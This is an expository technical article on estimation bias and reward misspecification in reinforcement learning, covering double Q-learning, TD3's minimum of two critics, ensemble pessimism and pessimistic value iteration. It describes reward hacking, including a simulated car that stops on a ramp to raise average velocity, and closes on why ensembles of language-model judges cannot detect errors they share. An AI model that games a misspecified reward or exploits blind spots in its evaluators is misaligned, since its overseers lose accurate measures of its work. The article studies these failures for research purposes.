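# Value estimation error and reward misspecification in pessimistic reinforcement learning

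## Estimation error and reward error: the background

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns from experience which actions bring the most reward. The agent can go wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can predict an action's reward inaccurately, or it can accurately predict a reward that measures the wrong thing. A common remedy for inaccurate predictions is pessimism, which means acting on a deliberately low estimate of value, for example by training several predictors and using the lowest prediction. How well pessimism protects against a wrong reward depends on where each error comes from.

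### Agent, critic and target

At each time step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, and receives a reward r and a new state s′. Its policy, π, is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some step onward, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the reward function, which defines what the agent should do, from the learning algorithm, which determines how to do it.

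Many algorithms also train a critic, a function Q(s, a) that predicts the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Waiting for the whole return to come in would be slow, so the algorithm trains the critic on a target that it can compute after a single step, given here in the form that Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, use:

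y = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action that the policy picks in the next state. Only r comes from outside the critic. The rest of the target is the critic's own prediction, usually from a slightly outdated copy of the network (the target network) so that the target stays fixed for a while. Researchers call this use of the critic's own predictions bootstrapping. It passes an error in the value of one state into the values of all the states that lead to it. Below, estimation error means a critic's prediction minus the return that the policy actually earns under the reward used in training.

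### True reward and training reward

The r in that formula is the training reward, r̃. It may be a function that a programmer wrote, a measurement, or the output of a reward model, which is a network trained on human preferences or labels. The true reward, r*, expresses what the designer wants, and the agent usually never observes it. Researchers call r̃ a proxy when it stands in for r*. The reward error for a state and action is r̃(s, a) − r*(s, a).

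Reward hacking is a change of policy that raises return under the training reward and lowers it under the true one. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives an example from a traffic simulator. The designer wants short commutes, but the training reward measures average velocity. The policy controls a car that has to merge from a ramp onto a highway. With a small policy network, the car merges and slows the traffic a little. With a larger network, it stops on the ramp and stays there. The cars on the highway greatly outnumber those on the ramp, so average velocity rises, but the average commute also gets longer because the passengers on the ramp never arrive.

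The underlying fault is reward misspecification, a systematic reward error that more data labelled in the same way does not remove. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, uses a narrower definition that counts a reward as misspecified only if it fails to preserve the order in which the true reward ranks outcomes. The narrower definition is reasonable because some reward errors are harmless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the training reward gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, it never ranks a plan above one that the owner prefers. If it gives a reward for the attic alone, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would rather have the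 two rooms cleaned.

Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. But *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability, which only requires such a pair to exist, leaves open whether the policy that training produces does any harm.

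### Why the chosen action looks too good

Overestimation bias occurs even when the training reward is exactly right. A critic whose errors average zero will still overestimate the value of the actions that the agent chooses, because the agent chooses them for their high estimates.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed overestimation in Q-learning, whose target contains the highest estimate in the next state, max Q(s′, a′). They took n actions of equal value and gave each estimate an independent error, uniform between −ε and ε. The highest estimate then exceeds the correct value by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, which raises the target by γ times that amount. The excess is ε/3 with two actions and about 0.82ε with ten. It disappears when the best action's value is so much higher than the others that the error ranges no longer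 overlap. Hwang and Hong (2025), in *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods*, derive the direction of the bias from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages.

Bootstrapping then compounds the error. Thrun and Schwartz worked out how accurate the critic must be for the agent to learn a path to a goal worth 1. In their worst case, a path of 60 steps with five actions per state requires ε below 0.00943, less than a hundredth of the reward. They also trained a simulated robot to drive around an obstacle to a goal. With some function approximators, the learned values exceeded the correct ones by 10 or more, although no return in the task could be higher than 1.

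Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010) gives a cleaner demonstration. The agent plays roulette, choosing among 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, and one action that leaves the table for a reward of zero. After 100,000 rounds of updates on every action, one version of Q-learning produced value estimates between $22.63 and $22.67 for every bet. The reward was correct on every spin, and the error came entirely from taking maxima over noisy estimates and feeding those maxima back into the targets.

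In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved a lower bound on overestimation that holds whatever the source of the errors, even if they are not random. If m actions have equal value, and their estimates have errors that sum to zero with mean square C > 0, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). They also noted that overestimating all values by the same amount does not change the ranking of actions or the policy, so the harm comes from errors that differ between states and actions.

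### From double Q-learning to the minimum of two critics

Van Hasselt's 2010 remedy, Double Q-learning, trains two critics on separate experience. The algorithm picks the action that one critic values most highly and uses the other critic's value for that action in the target. Since the second critic's errors do not affect the choice, they do not bias the value upward. The value can still be too low, because whenever the first critic might favor an action that is not the best, the expected value of the chosen action is below the best action's value.

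Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver applied the idea to DQN (the deep Q-network), which plays Atari video games from screen pixels. They found that DQN overestimated action values in all 49 games they tested. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell as the estimates rose sharply. In their version, Double DQN, the current network chooses the action and the target network estimates its value. This change raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7% of a human player's. Overestimation did not always hurt performance, since plain DQN played Pong optimally despite slightly inflated values.

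Double DQN follows the original Double Q-learning rather loosely, since it trains one network and uses an older copy of that network as the second estimator. *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) returns to training two value functions that bootstrap from each other. This reduced overestimation more than Double DQN did and performed better in aggregate over 57 Atari games.

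The similarity of the two networks matters more in actor-critic methods, where a separate network, the actor, learns the policy by following the critic's gradient. The policy there changes slowly, and Fujimoto and colleagues found that the current and the older network were too alike for the older one to serve as an independent check. Training two critics helped, but not enough: the critics learn from the same store of experience and appear in each other's targets, so they are not independent either. Their answer, the core of an algorithm called TD3, was clipped double Q-learning. It trains both critics on the target

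y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

Taking the minimum of the critics' estimates accepts a downward bias. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, calls the minimum deliberately pessimistic and gives the usual defence that underestimates may slow learning, whereas overestimates drive the actor toward actions that only appear valuable. Ensembles of critics remain the standard remedy; *VaDar* (2026), for instance, trains ten by default.

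The defence is reasonable, but it can make learning settle on the wrong values. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, built a two-state problem in which staying put earns 1.1 per step and moving on earns 1 per step for ever. With γ = 0.99, the correct value of staying is 110. Double Q-learning with noisy updates can settle near 100.2 instead, where the agent makes the better choice only 62% of the time. Clipped double Q-learning has the same defect in a slightly altered problem.

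### Ten actions, two critics and one wrong bonus

In a simple example for comparing the two errors, an agent chooses once among ten actions, each truly worth 0. A critic's estimate of each action is the correct value plus an independent error from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

With one critic, that highest estimate averages 1.54, so the agent expects 1.54 but gets 0. The figure comes from a table by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler, who named the effect the optimizer's curse. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the table.

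Now train a second critic with errors independent of the first, and let the agent rank actions by the lower of the two estimates. The lower of two standard normal draws averages −0.56, so every action now looks worse than it is. The highest of these ten minimums averages about 0.67. More than half of the overestimation is gone. (If one critic alone chooses the action and the minimum only values it, the average drops to about −0.05.)

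Now suppose the training reward mistakenly adds 3 to one of the ten actions. Both critics learn from that reward, so both estimates for that action centre on 3. The lower of the two estimates is 3 − 0.56 = 2.44 on average.

| Average estimate | One critic | Minimum of two |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary action | 0 | −0.56 |
| The highest of ten ordinary actions | 1.54 | 0.67 |
| The action with the wrong bonus | 3 | 2.44 |

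Taking the minimum lowers the bonus action's average estimate by 0.56, but it lowers the other nine actions' averages by the same amount, so the bonus action's average lead remains exactly 3. Adding critics does not reduce this lead. With ten critics, the minimum averages −1.54 for an ordinary action and 1.46 for the bonus action.

More accurate value estimates make the choice worse, if anything. While the critics are noisy, a lucky pair of errors occasionally makes another action rank highest. If more data cuts the standard deviation of the errors to 0.1, the minimum for the bonus action averages 2.94, and the highest minimum among the other nine actions averages less than 0.07. As the noise goes to zero, the agent picks the wrongly rewarded action every time.

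This choice does no harm here, because all ten actions have a true value of 0. But suppose the favoured action's true value is −1 and the reward error is 4 instead of 3. The training reward and every estimate stay the same, but the agent now reliably gets 1 less than it would from any other action. Any statistic computed from the critics would be the same in both cases.

### Three questions to keep apart

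Anyone who can run the policy can check whether the critic correctly predicts the return under the training reward, even without knowing the true reward. Fujimoto and colleagues did so by averaging the discounted return over 1,000 episodes and comparing it with the critic's predictions. They call that average an estimate of the "true value", as does most of the literature on overestimation. The term can be confusing because it means the correct return under the training reward, not the return under the true reward.

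Does the training reward match the true reward? A critic with zero estimation error is no evidence either way. Pan and colleagues could answer the question because they had written both rewards into their simulators themselves; a designer who could write down r* would normally just train on it. The two errors add up:

prediction − true return = (prediction − training return) + (training return − true return)

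The first bracket is estimation error. The second is the discounted reward error that the policy accumulates over the states and actions it visits. In the example, a single critic's estimate for the bonus action has an average estimation error of 0 and an average reward error of 3.

An ensemble can detect an error only if its members err differently. *RE-SAC* (2026), a paper on controlling bus fleets, writes the minimum as the average prediction minus a deduction. For two critics, the deduction is half the distance between their predictions, |Q₁ − Q₂|/2. A member-specific error widens that distance and increases the deduction. A fully shared error, such as the wrong bonus, moves both predictions together and leaves the deduction unchanged.

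Whether critics share an error does not reliably show whether it is a reward error or an estimation error, though. Critics that learn from the same experience can misjudge the same action in the same direction, and taking the minimum then does not correct the estimation error. Critics may also disagree about a wrongly rewarded action for an unrelated reason, such as because the action is rare in the data. Fujimoto and colleagues observe that the minimum favours states whose value estimates vary little, so it lowers the value of an unfamiliar action more, whether the action's reward is right or wrong. Pessimism can then steer the agent away from a bad action by luck. If the critics learned from different reward models, some of the reward error could also show up as disagreement.

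### Online and offline learning

Where the experience comes from affects all three answers. In online learning, the agent gathers its own data by acting, so its current policy determines what data it collects next. Many online algorithms also store earlier experience in a replay buffer and keep learning from it. In offline learning, as Levine and colleagues define it, the agent trains without acting in the environment, using a dataset that was collected once under some other policy.

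An online agent that overestimates an action's value will tend to try that action, and the lower-than-expected result enters the training data. This corrects estimation errors, though slowly and imperfectly (the Atari results above come from online agents). It doesn't correct a wrong bonus, because the agent receives the bonus again each time it tries the action, and the critics' uncertainty about the bonus decreases.

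An offline agent gets no such correction because it collects no new data. Its critics must estimate the value of actions that are rare or absent in the dataset, and the maximisation selects whichever of those they happen to overrate. Pessimism therefore has more error to correct offline, where it mostly keeps the agent close to the data support, the states and actions that the dataset contains. Its effect on a wrong reward depends on how often the wrongly rewarded action occurs in the dataset. If the action is rare, the critics have been trained on few examples of the inflated reward and will probably disagree about the action's value, so the deduction may be enough to rule it out. If the action is common, the critics agree on the inflated value and pessimism does not correct it.

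## Proofs about pessimistic critics

In the example with ten actions, the agent made a single choice. In longer tasks, critics bootstrap, so reward errors at later steps also enter the values of earlier steps. This holds for any number of critics.

### The reward error inside every estimate

A critic never fits its target exactly. Fujimoto and colleagues write the part left over, the temporal-difference error or TD-error, as δ:

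Q(s, a) = r + γ E[Q(s′, a′)] − δ(s, a)

Substituting the same expression for Q(s′, a′), and again at every later step, gives

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = E[ Σₖ γᵏ (rₜ₊ₖ − δₜ₊ₖ) ]

So the critic learns the expected discounted sum of reward minus TD-error. Writing the training reward r as r* + e, where e is the reward error, splits critic i's estimate into three sums:

Qᵢ = G* + W − Dᵢ

G* is the policy's true return, W is the discounted sum of the reward errors it meets, and Dᵢ is the discounted sum of critic i's TD-errors. For a fixed policy, G* and W are the same for every critic, because they depend only on the policy and the environment. A minimum therefore passes W through unchanged, and a standard deviation cancels it:

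min(Q₁, Q₂) = G* + W − max(D₁, D₂)

std(Q) = std(D)

W can be large even when the reward error at each step is small. With γ = 0.99, a constant error of 0.1 per step adds 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 to every estimate. Suppose the true return is 50 and the two critics' TD-errors sum to −4 and 1. Their estimates are then 64 and 59, whereas with a correct reward they would be 54 and 49. The estimates differ by 5 in both cases, so taking the minimum gives a value 2.5 below their average whether or not the reward is correct, and does not remove the 10 added by the reward error.

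A constant error does no harm if every episode never ends, because it raises the value of all policies equally. If episodes can end, it favours long ones. A policy that never finishes its task collects 10 points from the error, and one that finishes in 50 steps collects only about 4, so the error favours never finishing by about 6 points.

The formula also covers clipped double Q-learning, whose targets already contain a minimum, because δ includes any gap between a critic's estimate and its own one-step backup. The formula requires all the critics to evaluate the same policy, as they do in TD3 with its usual single actor. Fujimoto and colleagues also describe a version with two actors, in which each critic would accumulate the reward errors along a different policy's path.

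The split only rearranges terms, though, and a TD-error can offset a reward error. If a wrongly rewarded action never occurs in the data, no critic has learned its inflated reward. The TD-error at that action may then be about as large as the reward error and cancel it. The full W remains only where the critics have fitted the training reward well. The algebra also doesn't settle whether the TD-errors depend on the reward labels. If they do, a wrong reward might still affect the critics' disagreement.

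### Rewards and disagreement in very wide networks

In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) proved a theorem about offline ensembles that deduct one standard deviation from the mean estimate. They assumed infinitely wide networks because training such a network by gradient descent is equivalent to fitting a linear model. The network's prediction for a new input is its initial prediction plus a weighted sum of corrections at the data points. The weights come from the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly the network treats two inputs. At infinite width, the kernel is the same for every random initialisation and stays fixed during training.

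The procedure evaluates one fixed policy π. In each round it computes a target for every transition in the dataset, fits all the networks to their targets, and starts again. Let X be the state-action pairs in the dataset, R their reward labels, and X′ the pairs (s′, π(s′)) that come next. A matrix C holds the weights that turn values at X into predictions at X′. If each member uses its own predictions in its targets, one round gives

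Qᵢ(X′) ← Qᵢ⁰(X′) + C (R + γ Qᵢ(X′) − Qᵢ⁰(X))

where Qᵢ⁰ is the random function that member i computed before any training. Repeating this many times leads to

Qᵢ(X′) = B C R + B (Qᵢ⁰(X′) − C Qᵢ⁰(X)), with B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …

The series converges if γ times the norm of C is below 1. Otherwise the estimates are liable to diverge.

Only the part with Qᵢ⁰ differs between ensemble members, and it averages zero over random initialisations. The ensemble's mean is therefore BCR, and its standard deviation comes entirely from the part with Qᵢ⁰. The pessimism term contains the initial weights, the similarities between data points and the discount factor, but no reward labels. Adding an error vector e to the labels therefore shifts every member's predictions by BCe, including predictions for actions outside the dataset, but does not change the pessimism term.

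Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, reached the same result for critics that bootstrap continuously, which is closer to how deep reinforcement learning works in practice. In their formula, too, the rewards affect the mean of the ensemble but not its covariance. They then built a measure of uncertainty that uses no real rewards. A fixed random network g defines a synthetic reward, g(s, a) − γg(s′, a′), for which g is the exact value function. A second network learns from the synthetic rewards by bootstrapping. It recovers g where the data cover everything the policy will do later, and differs from g elsewhere. For infinitely wide networks, half the expected squared difference equals the variance of an ensemble of ordinary critics. One can therefore use a dataset without rewards to calculate how much the ensemble would disagree about a given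 policy.

These results have conditions, and real critics meet them only in part.

The policy is fixed in the proof, but during training the actor changes it to raise the pessimistic estimate, and the mean part of that estimate depends on the rewards. The training reward therefore affects which pairs make up X′ and how large their deduction is.

The theorem assumes infinitely wide networks. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested this assumption in a one-dimensional world where the policy always moves right and the dataset has a gap in the middle. Critics ought to be uncertain about every state to the left of the gap, because the policy still has to cross it. Networks of moderate width showed that pattern. As the width grew to 32,768 units under the theorem's assumptions, the spread between ensemble members collapsed towards the closed-form answer and the pattern faded. The pattern survived with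 a different scaling of the weights that lets wide networks learn features from the data, and the researchers suspect that feature learning explains the difference. In networks that learn features, the reward labels can affect how much members disagree. For instance, members might disagree more around a sudden jump in reward that is hard to fit, but this would happen whether the jump was correct or mistaken.

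The members also share all their data and differ only in their initial weights. This is the usual meaning of a deep ensemble, though *Epistemic Uncertainty and Observation Noise with the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2024) notes that in some ensembles the members' training sets only partly overlap. The members of those ensembles can have different values of R, which matters for noisy labels (discussed below).

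Ghasemipour and colleagues write in an appendix that their ensemble quantifies uncertainty only about the value function that a given learning procedure produces, not about the decision process itself. The reward function is part of the decision process, so the ensemble does not quantify uncertainty about the reward.

### A penalty that turns into a bonus

The theorem was mainly meant to compare two ways of computing targets. With independent targets, each ensemble member bootstraps from its own predictions, and the algorithm subtracts the standard deviation only at the end. With shared targets, every member trains on the same number, r + γ(mean − standard deviation). Shared pessimistic targets were more common in the literature the researchers reviewed. Clipped double Q-learning also uses them, but takes a minimum instead of subtracting the standard deviation from the mean.

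The two deductions are

independent: √E[(B(Q⁰(X′) − CQ⁰(X)))²]

shared: B √E[(Q⁰(X′) − CQ⁰(X))²]

The independent version carries each member's deviation back through time and then measures the spread, which cannot be negative. The shared version measures the spread at each pair and then multiplies by B. Some entries of B can be negative, because a model that extrapolates from data often gives some data points negative weight. If a row of B gives weights of 1 and −1.1 to two pairs that each have a spread of 1, the shared deduction is 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, and subtracting it raises the estimate to 0.1 above the mean. With independent targets and uncorrelated deviations, the deduction would be √(1 + 1.21), or about 1.49.

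Ghasemipour and colleagues tested how easily the shared deduction can become a bonus, using linear critics and randomly generated data. Each state and each action was a vector of 30 random numbers, γ was 0.5, and each dataset held five episodes of five steps. They ran the simulation 1,000 times and discarded the runs in which the estimates were liable to diverge. In 221 of the remaining runs, the deduction became a bonus for at least one state-action pair in the data, though the average estimate in those runs may still have been pessimistic. The researchers do not report how many runs they discarded, so the share of remaining runs with a bonus was at least 22%.

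The datasets in this simulation included rewards, also drawn at random, but the deduction did not depend on them. The mean part, BCR, is the same under both schemes. Independent targets fix a fault in how ensembles handle estimation error, which also mattered in the same researchers' benchmark experiments, but a wrong reward affects the value estimate exactly as it does with shared targets.

### Pessimistic value iteration

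The theorem about wide networks describes what an ensemble deducts, but it does not show that the deduction is large enough to prevent bad decisions. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) proved a guarantee of that kind for pessimistic value iteration. The task lasts H steps, rewards are undiscounted and lie between 0 and 1, and the dataset holds K episodes.

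The algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step it does the following:

1. From the data, it estimates the one-step backup of every state-action pair, meaning the expected reward plus the value of the next state.
2. It subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a) and clips the result to the range of possible returns.
3. It picks the action with the highest result in each state, and passes that result back as the state's value.

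The penalty Γ has to be an uncertainty quantifier, meaning that with probability at least 1 − ξ, the estimated backup is within Γ(s, a) of the correct one for all states, actions and steps at once.

To see why this helps, let ι(s, a) be the correct backup minus the algorithm's final estimate. Jin and colleagues show that the learned policy's regret, the return it loses compared with the best policy, is the sum of three terms:

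- *Spurious correlation* is the sum of −ι along the learned policy's path. It is large when the policy seeks out actions whose values the data happen to overstate.
- *Intrinsic uncertainty* is the sum of ι along the best policy's path. It reflects how little the data may reveal about the best policy.
- *Optimisation error* arises if the policy does not take the actions with the highest estimates. For a greedy policy it is zero or negative.

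Spurious correlation is the overestimation bias of the previous section, made worse by uneven data. If every action is worth 0 and the observed rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 observations has a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 1 for a single observation. A greedy agent will therefore often pick an action simply because the dataset contains it only once. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that exact rewards don't prevent this. In their example, good deeds usually lead to a good end state and bad deeds usually don't, but a small sample may contain several people who behaved badly and ended well, and an agent that ignores uncertainty can learn to copy them.

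Subtracting the penalty keeps ι between 0 and 2Γ, with high probability. The spurious correlation term can then no longer add to the regret, and what remains is

regret ≤ 2 Σₕ E[Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ)]

with the expectation taken along the best policy's path. The dataset can cover bad actions as poorly as it likes. Only its coverage of the best policy counts.

When rewards and transitions are linear in d known features φ(s, a), Jin and colleagues give the penalty as Γ = β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ is a matrix that adds up the features of the recorded state-action pairs. In the simplest case, a table with one entry per pair, the penalty is β/√(N + 1) for a pair with N records. If the dataset's coverage of the best policy grows in proportion to the dataset's size, the regret is at most of order d^(3/2) H² K^(−1/2), apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the bound takes four times as many episodes. They also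 proved that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, up to factors of d, H and logarithms.

The penalty again contains no reward labels. The labels enter the proof through an assumption the researchers call compliance, which requires the recorded rewards and next states to come from the decision process in question. A dataset labelled with a wrong reward r̃ complies with a decision process whose reward is r̃, so the theorem holds unchanged for that process. The "best policy" in the bound is then the best one under r̃.

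This guarantee applies only loosely to ensembles. Deng and colleagues extended the decomposition and the bound to discounted tasks without a fixed end. They use the standard deviation of several critics as the penalty, and justify it as an approximation to a Bayesian posterior rather than by proving that it exceeds the error everywhere. They found that ensembles trained on resampled data did not give good enough uncertainty estimates on their own, so their algorithm also imitates the recorded actions at first and gradually phases this out.

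### From training regret to true regret

Write J̃(π) for a policy's expected return under the training reward and J*(π) for its expected return under the true one. Let π* be the truly best policy and π̂ the learned one. Adding and subtracting the training returns of both policies splits the true regret, J*(π*) − J*(π̂), into three parts:

| Part | Formula |
|---|---|
| Regret under the training reward, measured against π* | J̃(π*) − J̃(π̂) |
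| Undervaluation of the best policy | J*(π*) − J̃(π*) |
| Overvaluation of the learned policy | J̃(π̂) − J*(π̂) |

The guarantee for pessimistic value iteration bounds the regret of π̂ under the training reward r̃, relative to the best policy under r̃. Since π* cannot beat that policy under r̃, the same bound holds relative to π*. More data labelled in the same way pushes the bound towards zero, provided the dataset covers the policy in the bound. The undervaluation of π* does not depend on the dataset. The overvaluation of π̂ changes only because π̂ changes, and the proof does not show that more data reduces it. More data may well increase it, since a learner that gets better at maximising r̃ also gets better at finding places where r̃ is too high.

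A single choice among three actions shows this at work. Suppose rewards are noisy with a standard deviation of 1, the penalty is 2/√N, and the data happen to give exact averages for the first two actions but a lucky draw for C:

| Action | Records | True reward | Training reward | Average in data | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 100 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
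| C | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.6 | −0.4 |

Without a penalty, the agent picks C because of the lucky draw. With the penalty, it picks B, the best action under the training reward. Pessimism therefore cuts regret under the training reward from 0.5 to 0 but raises true regret from 0.2 to 0.3. By the identity, this 0.3 is the sum of a training regret against A of 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, an undervaluation of A of 0, and an overvaluation of B of 0.6. Pessimism is not harmful in general, since true regret would have fallen with other numbers, but the guarantee covers only regret under the training reward.

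The undervaluation and the overvaluation add up to something simpler: the total reward error along the learned policy's path minus the total along the best policy's path. In terms of the occupancy measure d, which records how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted, this is

(1/(1 − γ)) Σ (d^π̂(s, a) − d^π*(s, a)) e(s, a)

where the occupancies of each policy sum to 1. An error that is the same everywhere cancels, and so does any error on pairs that both policies visit equally often. In the worst case, an error of at most 0.1 per step costs 20 points of return at γ = 0.99. That happens when the learned policy spends all its time where the reward is 0.1 too high and the best policy spends all its time where it is 0.1 too low.

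*How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contains a term of the same form. Its method gives unlabelled transitions a reward of zero, which introduces a systematic error wherever the correct reward is not zero. The term, called "reward bias", is the missing reward weighted by the difference in occupancy between the learned policy and the policy that collected the data. It is small if the two policies behave alike, which is one reason staying close to the data can limit the damage from a wrong reward. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) develops this idea into a proof.

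### Random noise and systematic error in the labels

All three parts of the true regret can be bounded for some kinds of reward error, such as the error from having few reward labels. In *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026) consider a dataset in which only a few transitions have reward labels. Their algorithm fits a linear reward model to those labels, lowers each prediction by a multiple of its uncertainty σ(s, a), and runs pessimistic offline learning on the result. With high probability, the lowered reward never exceeds the true reward, so it does not overvalue the learned policy. It can undervalue the best policy by an amount that depends on the average of σ along that policy's path, and more labels in the right places reduce this amount. In a test problem with 48 states, reaching 95% of the return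 from the full set of labels took 12 well-chosen labels or 132 randomly chosen ones.

To get a data term that does not depend on the reward, Zhang and colleagues argue that pessimism keeps the learned policy within the data. But the expectation in that term is taken under the best policy for the fitted reward, which may go outside the data, so this step of the proof has a gap. The argument from pessimistic value iteration fills the gap because it holds for any comparison policy, including π*.

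The more important assumption is that each label equals the true reward plus random noise that averages zero. The error in the fitted reward parameters then comes only from this noise and from ridge regression, which pulls the estimates slightly towards zero. Both effects fade as labels accumulate along all the features. If every label also contains a systematic error equal to b times the features, the parameter error gains a further term, Λ⁻¹XᵀXb, where X here holds the features of the labelled transitions. With a single feature that always equals 1, a ridge penalty of 1 and n labels, this term is b·n/(n + 1), and σ is 1/√(n + 1). For b = 0.5, going from 99 to 9,999 labels raises the term from 0.495 to almost exactly 0.5 but lowers σ from 0.1 to 0.01. The deduction therefore shrinks while the systematic error remains, and the lowered reward ends up above the true one.

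Whether an ensemble of critics can detect noisy labels depends on how its members get their data. If they all train on the same labels, they all fit the same noise. In the theorem about wide networks, the noise is part of R, so it shifts the mean of the ensemble's predictions without changing their spread, as a systematic error does. An ensemble whose members differ only in their initial weights therefore can't detect either one.

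Training each ensemble member on a bootstrapped dataset makes the spread between members reflect noise in the labels, but not an error shared by every label. (This is the statistical bootstrap, which resamples data, not the bootstrapping in a critic's target.) Each dataset is drawn at random with replacement from the records, so a label that is high by chance may appear twice in one dataset and not at all in another. If an action has 25 labels with a noise of standard deviation 1, the members' averages will differ with a standard deviation of about 0.2. The overall average typically has an error of the same size, so the deduction is about right. If every label is then raised by 0.5, each member's average also rises by 0.5 and the spread stays at 0.2. With 2,500 labels, the spread falls to about 0.02, but the shared error is still 0.5.

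A mistake can also look random in each label and still be systematic. If a faulty sensor adds 3 to one label in ten at random, the average label is 0.3 too high. Resampled datasets contain different numbers of faulty labels, so the members disagree, but with 100 labels the faults contribute a spread of only about 0.09, which shrinks with more data. The disagreement measures uncertainty about the average label and doesn't show how far that average is from the true reward.

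If a different person labels the data for each critic, the critics' estimates can differ because of the labellers' systematic errors as well as noise. For example, if three labellers overrate an action by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, their critics differ by up to 0.6, and taking the minimum reduces the error to 0.2. If all three overrate it by 0.5, the critics agree and the minimum keeps the full error.

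## Proofs about errors that all ensemble members share

When labellers overrate an action by different amounts, the ensemble members' errors are only partly shared. The benefit of adding members then depends on how strongly their errors correlate.

### How many members an ensemble is worth

Suppose each of J members makes an error with mean zero and variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. The variance of their mean error is the sum of all the entries in the errors' covariance matrix, divided by J². The matrix holds J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρσ², so

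Var(ē) = σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With independent members the variance would be σ²/J. The number of independent members that would give the same variance is the effective size:

J_eff = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, five members are equivalent to 1.67 independent members, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.98. The equivalent number stays below 1/ρ, which is 2 here, however large the ensemble. A hundred members reduce the standard deviation of the error to 71% of a single member's, compared with 10% if they were independent.

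*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured ρ for language models that judge other models' answers. Its main group of ten judges (five open-weight models with two prompts each) had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made the group equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies were right on 91–93% of the answer pairs in one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges.

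A group of judges with a small effective size can still be accurate. The majority vote of those three judges was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed group of eleven with an effective size of 3.83. The average correlation also doesn't capture the pattern of errors. Hossain and colleagues found that when a few judges shared a weakness, the measured correlation could fall even as majority votes became less reliable.

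### Shared and individual parts of an error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, asked what happens when a system searches for answers that an ensemble of judges or reward models scores highly. They write member j's score for an answer as

rⱼ = q + bⱼ + eⱼ

where q is the answer's true quality, bⱼ is an offset that depends only on the prompt, and eⱼ is an error that varies between answers and averages zero over the candidates. The offset raises all answers to a prompt equally, so it can't change which one wins.

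They then split the error into a shared part c and an individual part uⱼ, so that eⱼ = c + uⱼ. If these parts are independent of one another and all members have the same offset, then

Var(ē) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

E[D] = Var(u)(J − 1)/J

D is the members' disagreement, the average squared distance between their scores and the mean score. The shared part, c, appears only in the first formula. Suppose an ensemble of four members has Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.1. Its disagreement averages 0.075, and the variance of its mean error is 1.025. A second ensemble of four, with Var(c) = 0 and Var(u) = 1, has an average disagreement of 0.75 and an error variance of 0.25. The first ensemble disagrees a tenth as much as the second on average, but its error variance is about four times as large.

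These formulas describe a mean, but the minimum keeps the shared part too, just as it keeps the reward errors W in critics' estimates.

### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab's central proof takes two lines. Let h be any function of the prompt and answer that averages zero over the candidates. Add h to the true quality and subtract it from every member's error:

rⱼ = (q + h) + bⱼ + (eⱼ − h)

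The proof changes the true quality and the shared error by amounts that cancel, so every score stays the same. Suppose three members give one answer 7, 8 and 9, and another answer 4, 5 and 6. If the true qualities are 8 and 5, the mean scores are correct. If the true qualities are 5 and 8, the members share an error of +3 on the first answer and −3 on the second, and the worse answer gets the higher mean score. The two cases cannot be distinguished from the scores, and adding members or using a better statistic would not help, because every score would still be the same in both cases.

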